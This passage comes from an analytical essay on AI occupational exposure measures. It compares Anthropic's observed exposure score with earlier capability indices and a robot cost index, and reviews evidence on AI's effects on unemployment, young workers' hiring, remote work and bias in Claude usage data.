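| No recorded use | 0 | 5% |

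They lowered the figure to 40% for 223 heavily used tasks that people mostly do together with Claude, many of them in teaching, counseling and scholarly writing. They then averaged each occupation's result with a similar score based on ChatGPT use at work. OpenAI had published those data for only 41 broad activities, so this half of the measure is much cruder.

Steele and Cruz's percentages are assumptions about what AI could soon do, not estimates from the work Claude completed. Their average occupation scores 23.6%, about three times the average for observed exposure. Much of this gap comes from the assumed percentages, including the 5% for tasks that nobody brought to Claude, and from the ChatGPT half, which averages 32.7%. The gap is therefore not evidence that Massenkoff and McCrory's scores are too low.

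### Where teachers fall in each index

Teaching involves writing, explaining things and looking after people, so its rank depends heavily on which of these an index measures. Published comparisons mostly cover groups of occupations. Steele and Cruz put jobs that involve helping or teaching people in a "Social" category, while the β and observed exposure figures cover education and library occupations.

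| Index | Where teaching falls | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Below manual and routine office work | Social skills count as obstacles to automation |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Near the average | Scores differ little between categories |
| Webb | Relatively low | Few AI patents resemble teaching tasks |
| Felten and colleagues | Among the most exposed | Verbal and explanatory abilities count heavily |
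| Theoretical exposure | 61.7%, a middling figure | Models can help with lessons and grading but not supervision |
| Observed exposure | 18.2%, below office work and sales | Many tasks lack enough work use, and collaborative use counts less |
| Steele and Cruz | In the most exposed category | People often use Claude for lesson plans and explanations |

High school teachers score high on Felten's index and low on Webb's, so a teacher looking for career advice could find support for very different conclusions. The scores don't contradict each other, because the indices don't all measure the same thing. A teacher may have the abilities that AI applications imitate, spend much of the day on work that needs an adult in the room, and use Claude mainly to prepare lessons.

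The last two rows are harder to reconcile, because both measures use Claude data from August 2025. Part of the difference probably comes from students. Steele and Cruz could not separate work from other use, so a student who asked Claude to explain photosynthesis could raise the score for teaching. Massenkoff and McCrory keep only work conversations on Claude.ai, which removes most of this effect. Their filter is clearly better for measuring what teachers do with AI.

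### How far the rankings agree

According to Steele and Cruz, the scores from Frey and Osborne, Brynjolfsson, and Webb have very little in common with one another or with later indices. The two most similar pairs are Steele and Cruz's own measure and observed exposure, and Felten's index and the automation score from Eloundou and colleagues.

The comparison between Felten and Eloundou is the more informative of the two. Both measure what AI could do in theory, but Felten and colleagues asked people about 52 abilities, while Eloundou and colleagues asked GPT-4 about some 19,000 tasks. Because the raters and units differ, agreement between the two is some evidence that theoretical exposure is a real property of jobs and not just a result of how one model rates tasks.

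A shared top occupation is weak evidence that two indices agree. Telemarketers rank in the top two in both Frey and Osborne's index and the GPT-4 automation scores, but the two sets of scores are uncorrelated overall. Both methods happen to rate reading from a sales script as easy to automate.

Steele and Cruz's measure has a correlation of 0.89 with observed exposure, which is high, especially since only one of them uses β. But the two measures aren't independent, because half of Steele and Cruz's measure also comes from Claude data. That half largely determines the ranking because its scores vary more, with a standard deviation of 10.8 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the ChatGPT scores, which all lie between 27% and 40%. Based on these figures, the combined measure should correlate with its Claude half at about 0.98 or higher.

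The correlation is better read as a test of how much the processing of Claude data matters. Steele and Cruz left out the feasibility gate, the work filter and the time shares, and they devised a different scale, yet the two measures rank occupations similarly. This fits Massenkoff and McCrory's report that their own alternative choices hardly changed the ranking. The correlation doesn't show whether records from ChatGPT or Gemini would produce the same ranking. Steele and Cruz treated the two measures as overlapping and dropped observed exposure from their cross-index average to avoid counting Claude use twice.

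Schaal also found large disagreements among the early indices, with a correlation of only 0.31 between Webb's and Felten's. Schaal's own index uses neither current capabilities nor use. It is based on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as mathematics, are often easy for machines, while walking and grasping are the reverse. Three language models rated each O\*NET task on four properties:

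- how much human performance at the task varies
- how much digital data on the task exists for training
- how far the task depends on knowledge that is hard to put into words
- whether the human brain processes that kind of task more efficiently than a neural network does

Management, science and engineering came out as the most exposed fields, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least.

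Schaal's index is meant not to go out of date with each new model, whereas observed exposure should change with each new sample of use. Schaal's scores correlate at 0.72 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, despite a very different prompt. Schaal takes this as support for having AI models rate tasks, but the support is moderate at best, because language models reading the same O\*NET descriptions could make the same mistakes. One of the three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated nearly every job with "technician" in its title as highly exposed, which probably explains why pharmacy technicians are among Schaal's five most exposed occupations.

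Schaal concludes that older indices are hardly related to newer ones, and describes the new index as negatively correlated with Felten's. This description is based on a regression that also includes β and several other indices, in which Felten's scores have a slightly negative relationship with Schaal's after accounting for the rest. The two could still rise together when compared directly, so the result doesn't contradict Steele and Cruz's finding that Felten's index resembles the newer ones.

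### The claim that earlier indices overpredicted

An appealing argument for observed exposure is that adding usage data should produce better forecasts. Earlier indices flagged many jobs as vulnerable, but those jobs didn't shrink. On this view, the indices were wrong because they measured what AI could feasibly do, not what people used it for.

Outlook Business' *What Jobs Will AI Replace?* credits Anthropic with part of this argument, describing several occupations "previously labelled as highly vulnerable to AI disruption" that kept growing. Massenkoff and McCrory gave no such examples, as they were writing about offshoring, the movement of work to other countries.

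Massenkoff and McCrory write in their introduction that the record of past approaches "gives reason for humility". A prominent offshorability index, which they attribute to Alan Blinder and colleagues (2009), identified "roughly a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable", but a decade later most of those jobs had "maintained healthy employment growth", for which they cite Adam Ozimek's *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (2019). They also cite Massenkoff's 2025 study of the US government's occupational forecasts, which found that the forecasts got the direction right but "added little predictive value beyond linear extrapolation of past trends". They don't claim that earlier AI indices overpredicted job losses, or that usage data would have fixed Blinder's index.

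The broader argument has problems at every step.

Among the earlier indices, Frey and Osborne's flagged many jobs; its average probability of automation was 0.5. Felten's scores average zero by construction and show only whether an occupation is more or less exposed than others. Brynjolfsson's and Webb's scores also have no natural cutoff above which a job counts as vulnerable. These three indices only rank jobs, so they can't flag too many, though they can rank them in the wrong order.

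The offshoring case supports the claim that flagged jobs did not shrink, but only for offshoring. Even there, growth in the flagged jobs is not enough to show that the index was useless. If those jobs grew by 5% over a decade while all other jobs grew by 15%, the index would still have identified the jobs that did worse. There is some evidence that the early AI indices were informative too. Steele and Cruz describe a study in which Daron Acemoglu and colleagues applied three of them to US job postings from 2010 to 2018. Firms with high exposure posted more AI-related jobs and fewer other jobs, and Felten's index predicted the AI-related postings somewhat better than Webb's or Brynjolfsson's did.

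One possible explanation for the offshoring result is that the index measured feasibility instead of use. Perhaps companies could have moved the work abroad but found it too costly to coordinate. But they may also have moved some of it, become more productive and hired more people at home. Usage data would have corrected the index in the first case, but made its mistaken prediction look stronger in the second. The explanation also fits the government forecasts poorly, because forecasters predicted employment directly and still added little to a straight-line extrapolation of past trends.

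Technology can automate some of a job's tasks without causing job losses, as happened with bank tellers. ATMs took over much of the handling of deposits and cash, yet the number of tellers grew between 1975 and 2010. The usual explanation, which Steele and Cruz recount, is that ATMs led banks to open more branches, where tellers sold financial products. A score based on ATM use would have correctly rated tellers as exposed, but it would have been a bad forecast of their employment over those 35 years.

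There is a decent case that adding usage data should improve forecasts. If people already use Claude for a task, at least some of them have overcome any legal, technical or practical obstacles, which a capability rating can't show. The economists Edlich and Slok (2026) also preferred usage data, choosing Anthropic's records over theoretical measures to study 321 occupations in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*.

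The drawback is that use appears later than capability. An occupation in which employers will adopt AI next year can score zero today, even if its β is already high. Observed exposure may therefore be better at identifying where AI is starting to affect work than at predicting where it will do so in five years. Massenkoff and McCrory describe the first purpose, writing that tracking the gap provides insight into economic changes "as they emerge". The offshoring story can't show whether the score forecasts employment better than β does, which has to be tested empirically.

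### Two replies on behalf of the older measures

One reply is that β was a judgment about possible time savings, not a forecast of automation. Lund and colleagues describe the 2023 scores as the share of tasks that a tool can assist with, measured for particular AI systems at a particular moment. They fault policy analyses that still use those scores to work out who will be harmed and when, without considering newer research that responds to the scores' limits. On this view, the people who misused the scores are responsible for many of the failed predictions.

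This reply is right about what β means, but the distinction makes less difference in practice than one might expect. When Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4 rate full automation separately, the ratings correlated with β at about 0.94 across tasks. GPT-4's ratings apparently made little distinction between tasks that a model could speed up and tasks that it could take over, so ranking tasks by β would have produced almost the same list as ranking them by automation potential.

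The reply is also a weaker defense of observed exposure than of β, because Massenkoff and McCrory present their score as a measure of displacement risk.

The other reply is that slow adoption does not mean a prediction has failed. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's researchers expect the lag between what AI could do and what people use it for to be temporary. If they are right, a capability index could look badly wrong for years before its predictions came true. This is roughly what happened with bank tellers, whose numbers fell by two-thirds after mobile banking spread in the 2010s, according to a 2026 essay by David Oks that Steele and Cruz cite. A 1975 prediction that technology would eliminate most teller jobs would have looked wrong in 2010 and largely right some years later, although the technology responsible turned out to be the smartphone.

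That is a reasonable defense of an index that comes without dates, but it also means that employment data can't be used to test the index. Forecasts with deadlines are easier to assess. Fortune also reported that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, expected AI to replace most professional work within a year to 18 months, a prediction that can be checked fairly soon. To test β or observed exposure, an economist has to add a claim about timing.

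### Robots: capability against cost

Anthropic's robot exposure index of September 2026, *What work can robots do?*, treats the gap between possible and actual use differently. It covers physical work, where there are no chat records to count. It rates whether a robot can do each task, then estimates whether the robot would be cheaper than a person.

최 (2026) reports in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, a Korean news article, that physical tasks take up 46% of US working time and that robots can do 74% of that, or 34% of all working time. The 74% includes work by robots that can operate only in places designed for them, such as assembly lines, by others that can manage in fairly orderly places like warehouses, and by a few that can cope with unpredictable places like public roads.

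Nearly all of this exposure disappears when cost is considered, because robots are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. That is about one-hundredth of the work they can do, if both figures refer to working time. Packing is one of the exceptions, since robots can do 97% of the work. Welding is more typical: a robot with a camera can weld, but automating the whole job also requires moving large parts, climbing ladders and checking quality, which makes it about five times as expensive as a human welder.

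The estimate is fairly sensitive to price at first. A further 20% drop in robot prices would raise the competitive share from 0.3% to 0.8% of working time. The 40-year estimate for reaching 10% assumes that prices keep falling by roughly 3% a year, which would make robots about 70% cheaper than now.

Observed exposure measures how much AI is used for a task, but not why a task has no use. The robot index shows where price is an obstacle without counting the robots at work. A company might buy a robot that costs more than a worker because it can't find staff or because the work is dangerous, and it might refuse a cheaper one because customers want to deal with a person. A cost estimate for each language model task would be a useful addition to observed exposure, although for most office work the price of the model is probably a smaller obstacle than the cost of reorganizing the work and checking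 the results.

The robot index also provides some evidence that measures of feasibility alone can help indicate what happens to workers, at least over decades. Anthropic found that, over the past 50 years, jobs more exposed to robots had larger declines in wages and employment than other jobs. But Anthropic built the index after those declines, and some of the same jobs were also hurt by imports, so this is weaker evidence than a successful forecast.

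People exposed to robots are more likely to be men, less educated and lower paid, which is nearly the reverse of the pattern for observed exposure. Anthropic estimates that about 80% of job tasks by working time are exposed to either robots or language models. The remaining tasks are highly interpersonal or need physical skills that robots lack. The 80% figure measures capability, so it is not comparable to the 8% average for observed exposure.

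Long-run trends may already be a poor guide to robot capability. According to Anthropic, robots have historically become able each year to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports much faster recent progress on five benchmarks the company has followed since January 2025. The best system now reaches an 80% success rate on 43% of their tasks, compared with 25% three months earlier and 17% a year before that.

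Faster progress on benchmarks doesn't directly change the 0.3%, because price was already the main constraint. Playground predicts that if the recent pace holds, within a year the top system could finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading benchmark for about $12 each. Someone earning $24 an hour works half an hour for $12, so the system would still be too expensive for a task that person can do in five minutes.

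The progress could also affect the usage data behind observed exposure. General language models now hold the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of systems built to control robots. If a restaurant ran a kitchen robot on Claude, the robot's requests could appear in Anthropic's API records and match a cook's tasks. The feasibility gate would still discard the records for any task with a β of 0. Those ratings assume a worker with a laptop and no robot.

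## Whether the scores track employment forecasts and outcomes

If observed exposure measures displacement risk, it should be related to what happens to jobs. Massenkoff and McCrory found a weak link between the measure and a government employment forecast, no link to unemployment, and a possible link to the hiring of young people.

### The government's projections

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment in every occupation ten years ahead. Massenkoff and McCrory regressed its projected growth for 2024 to 2034 on observed exposure, weighting occupations by current employment. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every additional 10 percentage points of exposure. They found no such relationship for β alone.

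On the fitted line, programmers, with 75% exposure, would have projected growth 4.5 percentage points lower than an occupation with zero exposure, a difference of less than half a point a year. Massenkoff and McCrory call the relationship slight, but they count it as some validation of the measure because the Bureau's analysts reached their estimates independently.

Agreement with the Bureau's projections is fairly weak validation, since nobody will know until 2034 whether they were right, and Massenkoff's own research found that such forecasts add little beyond a straight-line extension of past trends. If the projections mostly continue those trends, observed exposure could agree with them because people use Claude for work that was already in decline, with data entry a likely example. Lichtenberg reports that the Bureau projects slower growth for data entry workers, customer support representatives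 and technical writers, and the first two are near the top of the exposure ranking. Customer support is also a very large occupation, so it strongly influences a weighted regression.

A researcher could check this now by adding each occupation's employment growth before ChatGPT to the regression. It is harder to rule out that the analysts considered AI when making the projections. If they did, the agreement shows only that two groups of economists expect similar things.

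β shows no relationship, which suggests that usage data add some information that capability ratings lack. But that information could be about which office jobs were already shrinking.

### Unemployment since ChatGPT

Massenkoff and McCrory treat unemployment as the most important outcome because an unemployed person wants a job and hasn't found one, whereas a drop in job postings for one role might hurt nobody if openings in a related role increase. They use the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly US household survey, because it records unemployed people's last jobs. This lets them give an unemployed bookkeeper the exposure score for bookkeepers.

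They compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% whose occupations score zero, using data since 2016. They used difference-in-differences, which measures the gap between two groups before and after an event and treats the change in the gap as the event's effect. For example, if unemployment rose from 3.0% to 3.6% among exposed workers and from 6.0% to 6.4% among unexposed workers after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, they would estimate an effect of 0.2 percentage points. They would attribute the other 0.4 points to something that affected everyone.

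In the real data, the gap hardly changed. Unemployment rose slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that they could have detected a difference in unemployment of about 1 percentage point, which is enough to rule out catastrophic job losses. If everyone in the most exposed tenth of the workforce lost their job, unemployment in the most exposed quarter would rise from 3% to 43%, and the national rate would rise from 4% to 13%. A "Great Recession for white-collar workers" that doubled the top quarter's rate from 3% to 6% should also be visible.

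The most exposed quarter of the US workforce is about 40 million people, so nearly 400,000 of them could lose their jobs to AI without the test detecting it.

The result held up in several checks. When Massenkoff and McCrory moved the cutoff for "exposed" from the median to the 95th percentile, the estimated effect was always flat or negative, meaning exposed workers did no worse or even slightly better. They also found no clear effect when they looked only at workers aged 22 to 25, or when they replaced the survey answers with Department of Labor data on people claiming unemployment insurance.

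### Two very different groups

Difference-in-differences assumes that, without AI, the gap between the groups would have stayed the same. This is a strong assumption here because the groups already differed substantially before ChatGPT. In August to October 2022, the most exposed workers earned 47% more on average than unexposed workers. They were also 16 percentage points more likely to be women, 11 points more likely to be white and almost twice as likely to be Asian, and 17.4% of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of unexposed workers.

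Exposed and unexposed workers differ enough that the same economic conditions can affect them differently. During the pandemic, unemployment rose much more among unexposed workers, who are more likely to have in-person jobs, for reasons unrelated to AI. Smaller shocks since then could have moved the unemployment gap between the groups in either direction. Low-paid workers often lose their jobs first in an ordinary slowdown, so when the US labor market cooled after 2022, unemployment might have been expected to rise less among exposed workers, who tend to be better paid. If AI put some of them out of work at the same time, the two effects could have canceled out. Higher interest rates could have raised unemployment among exposed workers by hurting technology companies, which employ many of them.

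People can also move between the groups. If a laid-off data entry keyer becomes a bartender and then loses that job, the CPS records them as an unemployed bartender.

Comparing workers with similar pay and education but different exposure would make the test more convincing. But it would leave fewer people to compare, so an effect would have to be larger than 1 point to be detectable.

### Fewer job starts among the young

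Unemployment is a poor measure of what happens to people looking for their first job. Many of them have no previous occupation for the CPS to record, and some give up looking, which takes them out of the unemployment rate. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore also looked at hiring. The CPS interviews the same people in consecutive months, so the researchers could count how many 22- to 25-year-olds reported a job they hadn't had the month before and check whether it was in an exposed occupation.

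In 2024, the monthly share of young workers starting jobs in the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point, while the share starting jobs in unexposed occupations stayed at about 2%. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, young workers' job starts in exposed occupations were 14% lower than in 2022. Workers over 25 had no such decline.

The 14% result is only just statistically significant, and Massenkoff and McCrory tested several outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely. But a payroll study had already reported a decline among 22- to 25-year-olds, so they didn't pick this age group by searching for an effect.

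Even if the drop is real, it doesn't show that these young people are out of work. Massenkoff and McCrory point out that they may have stayed in their existing jobs, taken different ones or gone back to school. Surveys are also less reliable about job changes than about whether someone has a job. The 2022 baseline may matter too, since employers were hiring unusually fast that year.

Economists at the Dallas Fed found a similar pattern. Employment among young workers in exposed occupations was lower mainly because fewer people moved straight into work from outside the labor force, and layoffs contributed little. This would explain how hiring could fall while young people's unemployment stayed flat.

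### What payroll records show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) has much better data on young workers. It uses monthly payroll records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, covering millions of workers through September 2025. Employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen 6% since late 2022 among 22- to 25-year-olds but risen 6% to 9% among older workers.

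Employment of young programmers could fall because the companies that hire many of them had a bad year. To account for this, the researchers compared employment changes in more and less exposed jobs within the same firm at the same time. For the youngest group, they found a 16% decline in the more exposed jobs relative to the less exposed ones. The estimates for other ages were much smaller and not statistically significant.

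Before observed exposure existed, Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked occupations by β and used early Economic Index data to separate automation from augmentation. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly used Claude to automate tasks, but grew where use was most augmentative.

This is some of the best evidence for giving automated use more weight, but it also suggests that giving augmentation half weight may be too much. Augmentation alone can give an occupation a score of up to 50%, far above the average. The most exposed quarter of workers could therefore include some occupations where AI reduces employment and others where AI increases it, and these effects would partly cancel out in the unemployment test.

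In August, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated the study with data through June 2026, using a simpler comparison. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81), up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the researchers found no widespread job displacement.

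They describe these as facts about the labor market, not estimates of what AI caused, and they list several reasons for caution:

- Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic.
- The gap shrinks after controlling for how much education an occupation requires.
- The gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The sample contains only firms that were present throughout the period, and it has too many large firms and exposed occupations.

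The education result is hard to interpret. If AI mainly replaces knowledge that people learn in college, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect along with any unrelated trend among graduates.

### The remote-work explanation

Jobs that AI can help with are often jobs that people can do from home. Remote work spread just before generative AI did, and it may have made employers less willing to hire beginners, who are harder to train remotely.

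In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) tested this explanation with data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. When they looked at each factor separately, a two-standard-deviation increase in exposure to either AI or remote work predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they included both in the same model, the remote work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

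The timing also favors remote work over AI as an explanation. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the junior share of hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. A rough calculation in Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, attributes 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment between 2017–19 and 2022–24 to remote work. Temple University (2026) describes a study of CPS data through mid-2026 in which new workers earned about 1.8% less per hour in occupations where working from home is common. The study found no consistent negative effect of AI exposure.

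None of this rules out an effect of AI. Steele and Cruz report that AI exposure and remote-work exposure have a correlation of 0.7 in Lambert and Schindler's data, so their effects are hard to separate. If remote work is also easier to measure than AI exposure, its estimated effect will tend to include some of AI's. Steele and Cruz also cite research by Schubert in which firms that moved further toward remote work during the pandemic later mentioned AI more often in job postings, perhaps because writing down procedures for remote staff also makes work easier to automate.

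Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that their gap persisted after they controlled for remote work. They also argue that remote work would not explain why the declines are concentrated where people use AI for automation. That is a good argument for AI having some role, particularly in the gap's widening since 2025, but remote work probably explains much of the earlier decline. Massenkoff and McCrory's 14% drop could be due to either AI or remote work, since their two groups of occupations differ greatly in how many people can work from home.

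### Why an average may be a poor predictor

Observed exposure could measure AI use accurately and still predict employment badly, because the effect on a job may depend on which tasks AI does.

Gans and Goldfarb's O-ring argument is about jobs in which every step has to go right. If a product needs ten steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the product works about 60% of the time. If AI makes nine of the steps flawless and a worker still does the tenth, the product works 95% of the time. Improving the worker's step from 95% to 99% would have added 2.5 percentage points to the product's success rate before and now adds 4, so a careful worker is more valuable even though AI does nine of the ten steps. The employer may stop needing the worker only when AI can do the tenth step too.

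Software development may already fit this pattern. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), a Chinese news article about McCrory's July essay, reports that he cited data in which coding agents increased the amount of code 10 to 20 times but the number of software releases by only 30%. People still have to test the code, design the system and decide what to build. If he is right, an occupation's employment could hold steady as its exposure rises and then drop suddenly, and a regression on today's scores would not predict the drop.

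Hampole and colleagues argue that higher average exposure reduces demand for labor, but less so when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks. For example, two occupations could both have an observed exposure of 50%, one because people use Claude as an assistant for every task, and the other because businesses have fully automated half of the work and nobody uses Claude for the rest. Workers in the second occupation can spend the time they save on the remaining tasks, which may protect their jobs. A researcher could use the published task scores to calculate how concentrated each occupation's exposure is and test whether this improves predictions of employment.

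Steele and Cruz explain Autor and Thompson's argument that automating an occupation's expert tasks lets more people do the job but lowers its pay. Navigation software, for instance, lets people work as drivers without memorizing a city's streets. Automating the simple tasks instead raises pay and reduces the number of people who can do the job. Observed exposure weights tasks by time, not by the skill they require, so employment could rise in one occupation and fall in another with the same score. Steele and Cruz also cite a study of job postings in 39 countries by Klein Teeselink and Carey, who found slightly higher wages after ChatGPT's launch in jobs where the exposed tasks were the less skilled ones.

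If these theories are right, the flat unemployment result could be an average of gains and losses. It also would not show any effect on pay.

### Results since March 2026

McCrory repeated the unemployment comparison in July with newer data and again found that unemployment had not worsened, relative to other workers, for those in jobs where people use Claude to automate many of the tasks. Lichtenberg reports that McCrory doesn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. According to 凤凰网, McCrory also said that postings for software engineering jobs had been recovering since May 2025, faster than postings overall. He acknowledged that young people were finding it harder to get jobs in exposed occupations, but noted that employers had been hiring and firing less across the economy, which tends to hurt beginners first.

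Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used CPS data for June to August 2026, when many new graduates were looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking raised the recent graduates' rate by almost two percentage points but did not change this result. They found some evidence that unemployment was related to whether an occupation allows remote work.

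Economists at two regional Federal Reserve banks reached less reassuring conclusions. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, published by the Cleveland Fed in November, Kaymak (2026) found that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI's capabilities, especially among young workers. People in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, though they weren't leaving or losing jobs any faster. At the Richmond Fed, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) also found, in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, that job-finding rates had fallen more for unemployed workers in highly exposed occupations. In a follow-up, *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), they calculated that less-exposed workers accounted for about half of the overall decline in job-finding rates since mid-2023, so AI exposure was an important but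 not dominant factor.

These results may conflict less with McCrory's than they appear to. If a share *s* of workers lose or leave their jobs each month and a share *f* of unemployed people find one, the unemployment rate settles at:

*u* = *s* ÷ (*s* + *f*)

If *s* is 1% and *f* is 30%, the unemployment rate is 3.2%. If *f* falls to 25%, the rate rises to 3.8%. Finding a job has become a sixth less likely, but unemployment has risen by only 0.6 percentage points, too little for Massenkoff and McCrory's original test to detect. Measuring how long people take to find work is therefore probably a more sensitive way to find early effects.

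The studies also define exposure differently. Kaymak used a measure of what AI can do, while McCrory used one based on what people do with Claude. If a capability measure predicted unemployment better, that would be the opposite of the result for the government's projections and would weaken the case for adding usage data. The two studies don't show whether one does, because they differ in more than the measure. A fairer test would use β and observed exposure in the same analysis of job finding.

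The newest study, *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026), suggests that the kind of AI use matters more than the amount. Tsyvinski measured weekly use of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, using records from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many AI models. He rated each public US company by how closely its stock returns moved with that use, then compared the ratings with 34.8 million job postings. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to agents predicted 2.11% lower growth in postings over six months and 3.20% over nine. The lower growth was concentrated in non-senior jobs. Exposure to AI use in general had no significant relationship with postings once Tsyvinski controlled for exposure to agents.

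*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which Massenkoff and McCrory co-wrote, reports a similar pattern at one company. As Anthropic's use of agents grew, junior positions made up a smaller share of its technical hiring, and by August its interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Anthropic is far from a typical employer, and a smaller share of junior hires doesn't necessarily mean fewer of them.

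Tsyvinski's result supports the idea behind giving automated use extra weight, but it is about companies, and stock returns partly reflect what investors expect AI to do. Economists would still need to test whether agent use predicts hiring by occupation. The Economic Index's separate figures for Claude Code could be a starting point, at least for programming jobs.

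## Whether Claude's users can stand in for the workforce

Observed exposure describes occupations across the whole US workforce, but the usage data behind it come only from Claude. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, argue that scores built on one company's records partly measure who that company's customers are. They call this problem platform selection. (Michelle Yin also co-wrote the study which found that exposure ratings change with the AI model doing the rating.)

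### Selection between and within occupations

An occupation can account for much more or much less of Claude's use than its size would suggest. Yin and Ogut measure this selection between occupations with a ratio:

ψ = share of Claude conversations ÷ share of US employment

If ψ is 1, the occupation's share of Claude use matches its share of jobs. The table shows their figures for February 2026, with ψ worked out for Claude.ai:

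| Occupational group | Share of US jobs | Share of Claude.ai conversations | Share of API records | ψ for Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 32.3% | 51.7% | 9.5 |
| Arts and media | 1.4% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 7.4 |
| Education and library | 5.8% | 13.5% | 3.1% | 2.3 |
| Office and administrative | 11.8% | 9.4% | 17.6% | 0.8 |
| Management | 7.1% | 4.3% | 3.4% | 0.6 |
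| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.08 |
| Transportation | 8.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.02 |

These figures are based on the subject of each conversation, not the user's job. The Claude.ai shares probably also include conversations with students and hobbyists, which observed exposure mostly leaves out.

Selection can also occur within an occupation, if the people who use Claude do a different mix of tasks from their colleagues. If drafting memos made up 40% of accountants' Claude conversations but only 10% of their working time, conversation counts would overstate the importance of memos by a factor of four. Observed exposure avoids this error because it weights tasks by time share, but it still scores a task at zero if the accountants who do it rarely use Claude. Nobody can measure this kind of selection properly yet, since no representative survey records how much time workers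 spend on each O\*NET task.

Occupations with a high ψ also tend to have a high β, so the error doesn't average out like random noise. A larger sample of Claude conversations would make the scores more precise, but it wouldn't make Claude's users more typical of the workforce.

### Swapping the usage data

If exposure to AI were a fixed property of an occupation, it shouldn't matter much whose usage data went into the score. Yin and Ogut tested this with 13.1 million observations of workers from 2015 to 2024 in the American Community Survey, an annual survey by the US Census Bureau. They estimated how much employment changed after 2022 in more exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, then ran the same regression with ten exposure measures based on Claude and Microsoft Copilot.

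They say that they kept β fixed and changed only the source of the usage data. But according to their appendix, five of the ten measures are simply shares of Claude conversations and don't use β, and the Copilot score uses its own ratings of what AI can do.

The table shows the estimated change in employment, in percentage points, for an occupation one standard deviation more exposed than another:

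| Exposure measure | All years | Without 2020 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai share, December 2024 | −0.116 | −0.017 |
| Claude.ai share, August 2025 | −0.163 | −0.072 |
| Claude.ai share, February 2026 | −0.222 | −0.162 |
| API share, August 2025 | −0.144 | −0.062 |
| API share, February 2026 | −0.152 | −0.061 |
| Copilot score | −0.191 | −0.161 |
| Copilot score, reweighted | −0.110 | −0.036 |
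| Observed exposure | −0.139 | −0.003 |
| Observed exposure with February 2026 usage | −0.155 | −0.001 |
| Observed exposure, reweighted | −0.010 | −0.020 |

Yin and Ogut report that the estimates, excluding the reweighted measures, vary by a factor of 1.9. The smallest and largest both come from Claude.ai shares, 14 months apart, so the widest gap in the main results is between two dates on one platform, not between two companies. Some of that gap could be chance, because a formal test narrowly failed to reject that all ten measures have the same true effect on employment. The same test did reject this for wages and for labor force participation.

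To correct for selection between occupations, they divide each occupation's score by its ψ, so that occupations count according to their size in the workforce. This reweighting shrinks the estimate for observed exposure by 93%, from −0.139 to −0.010. The Copilot estimate shrinks by only 42%, which fits their theory, since Copilot's use is closer to the makeup of the workforce.

The 93% is less impressive than it sounds, because without the two pandemic years the estimate for observed exposure is already close to zero (−0.003) before any reweighting. The likely reason is that unexposed workers lost far more jobs in 2020, so exposed occupations seemed to fall behind as those workers returned. The original −0.139 probably reflects the pandemic more than AI or who uses Claude.

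Yin and Ogut also contradict themselves on whether exposed and unexposed occupations were on similar paths before 2023. They report in one place that none of seven measures fails this check, and in another that six of ten fail it. But they argue only that the answer depends on the usage data, so they don't need the regression to reveal AI's true effect. Dropping the pandemic years strengthens their argument, because the estimates then range from almost zero to −0.162.

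Their most striking result is a change of sign. When they rebuilt observed exposure from Claude.ai data alone, more exposed occupations lost employment. When they used API data alone, those occupations gained:

| Data | Claude.ai only | API only | Claude.ai only, without 2020 and 2021 | API only, without 2020 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | −0.087 | +0.015 | +0.006 | −0.042 |
| November 2025 | −0.098 | +0.041 | +0.048 | −0.047 |
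| February 2026 | −0.076 | +0.055 | +0.069 | +0.025 |

None of the API estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero. Without the pandemic years, the signs for August and November swap. It seems safer to conclude that this regression can't establish the direction of the effect with either channel's data than that the two channels show opposite effects.

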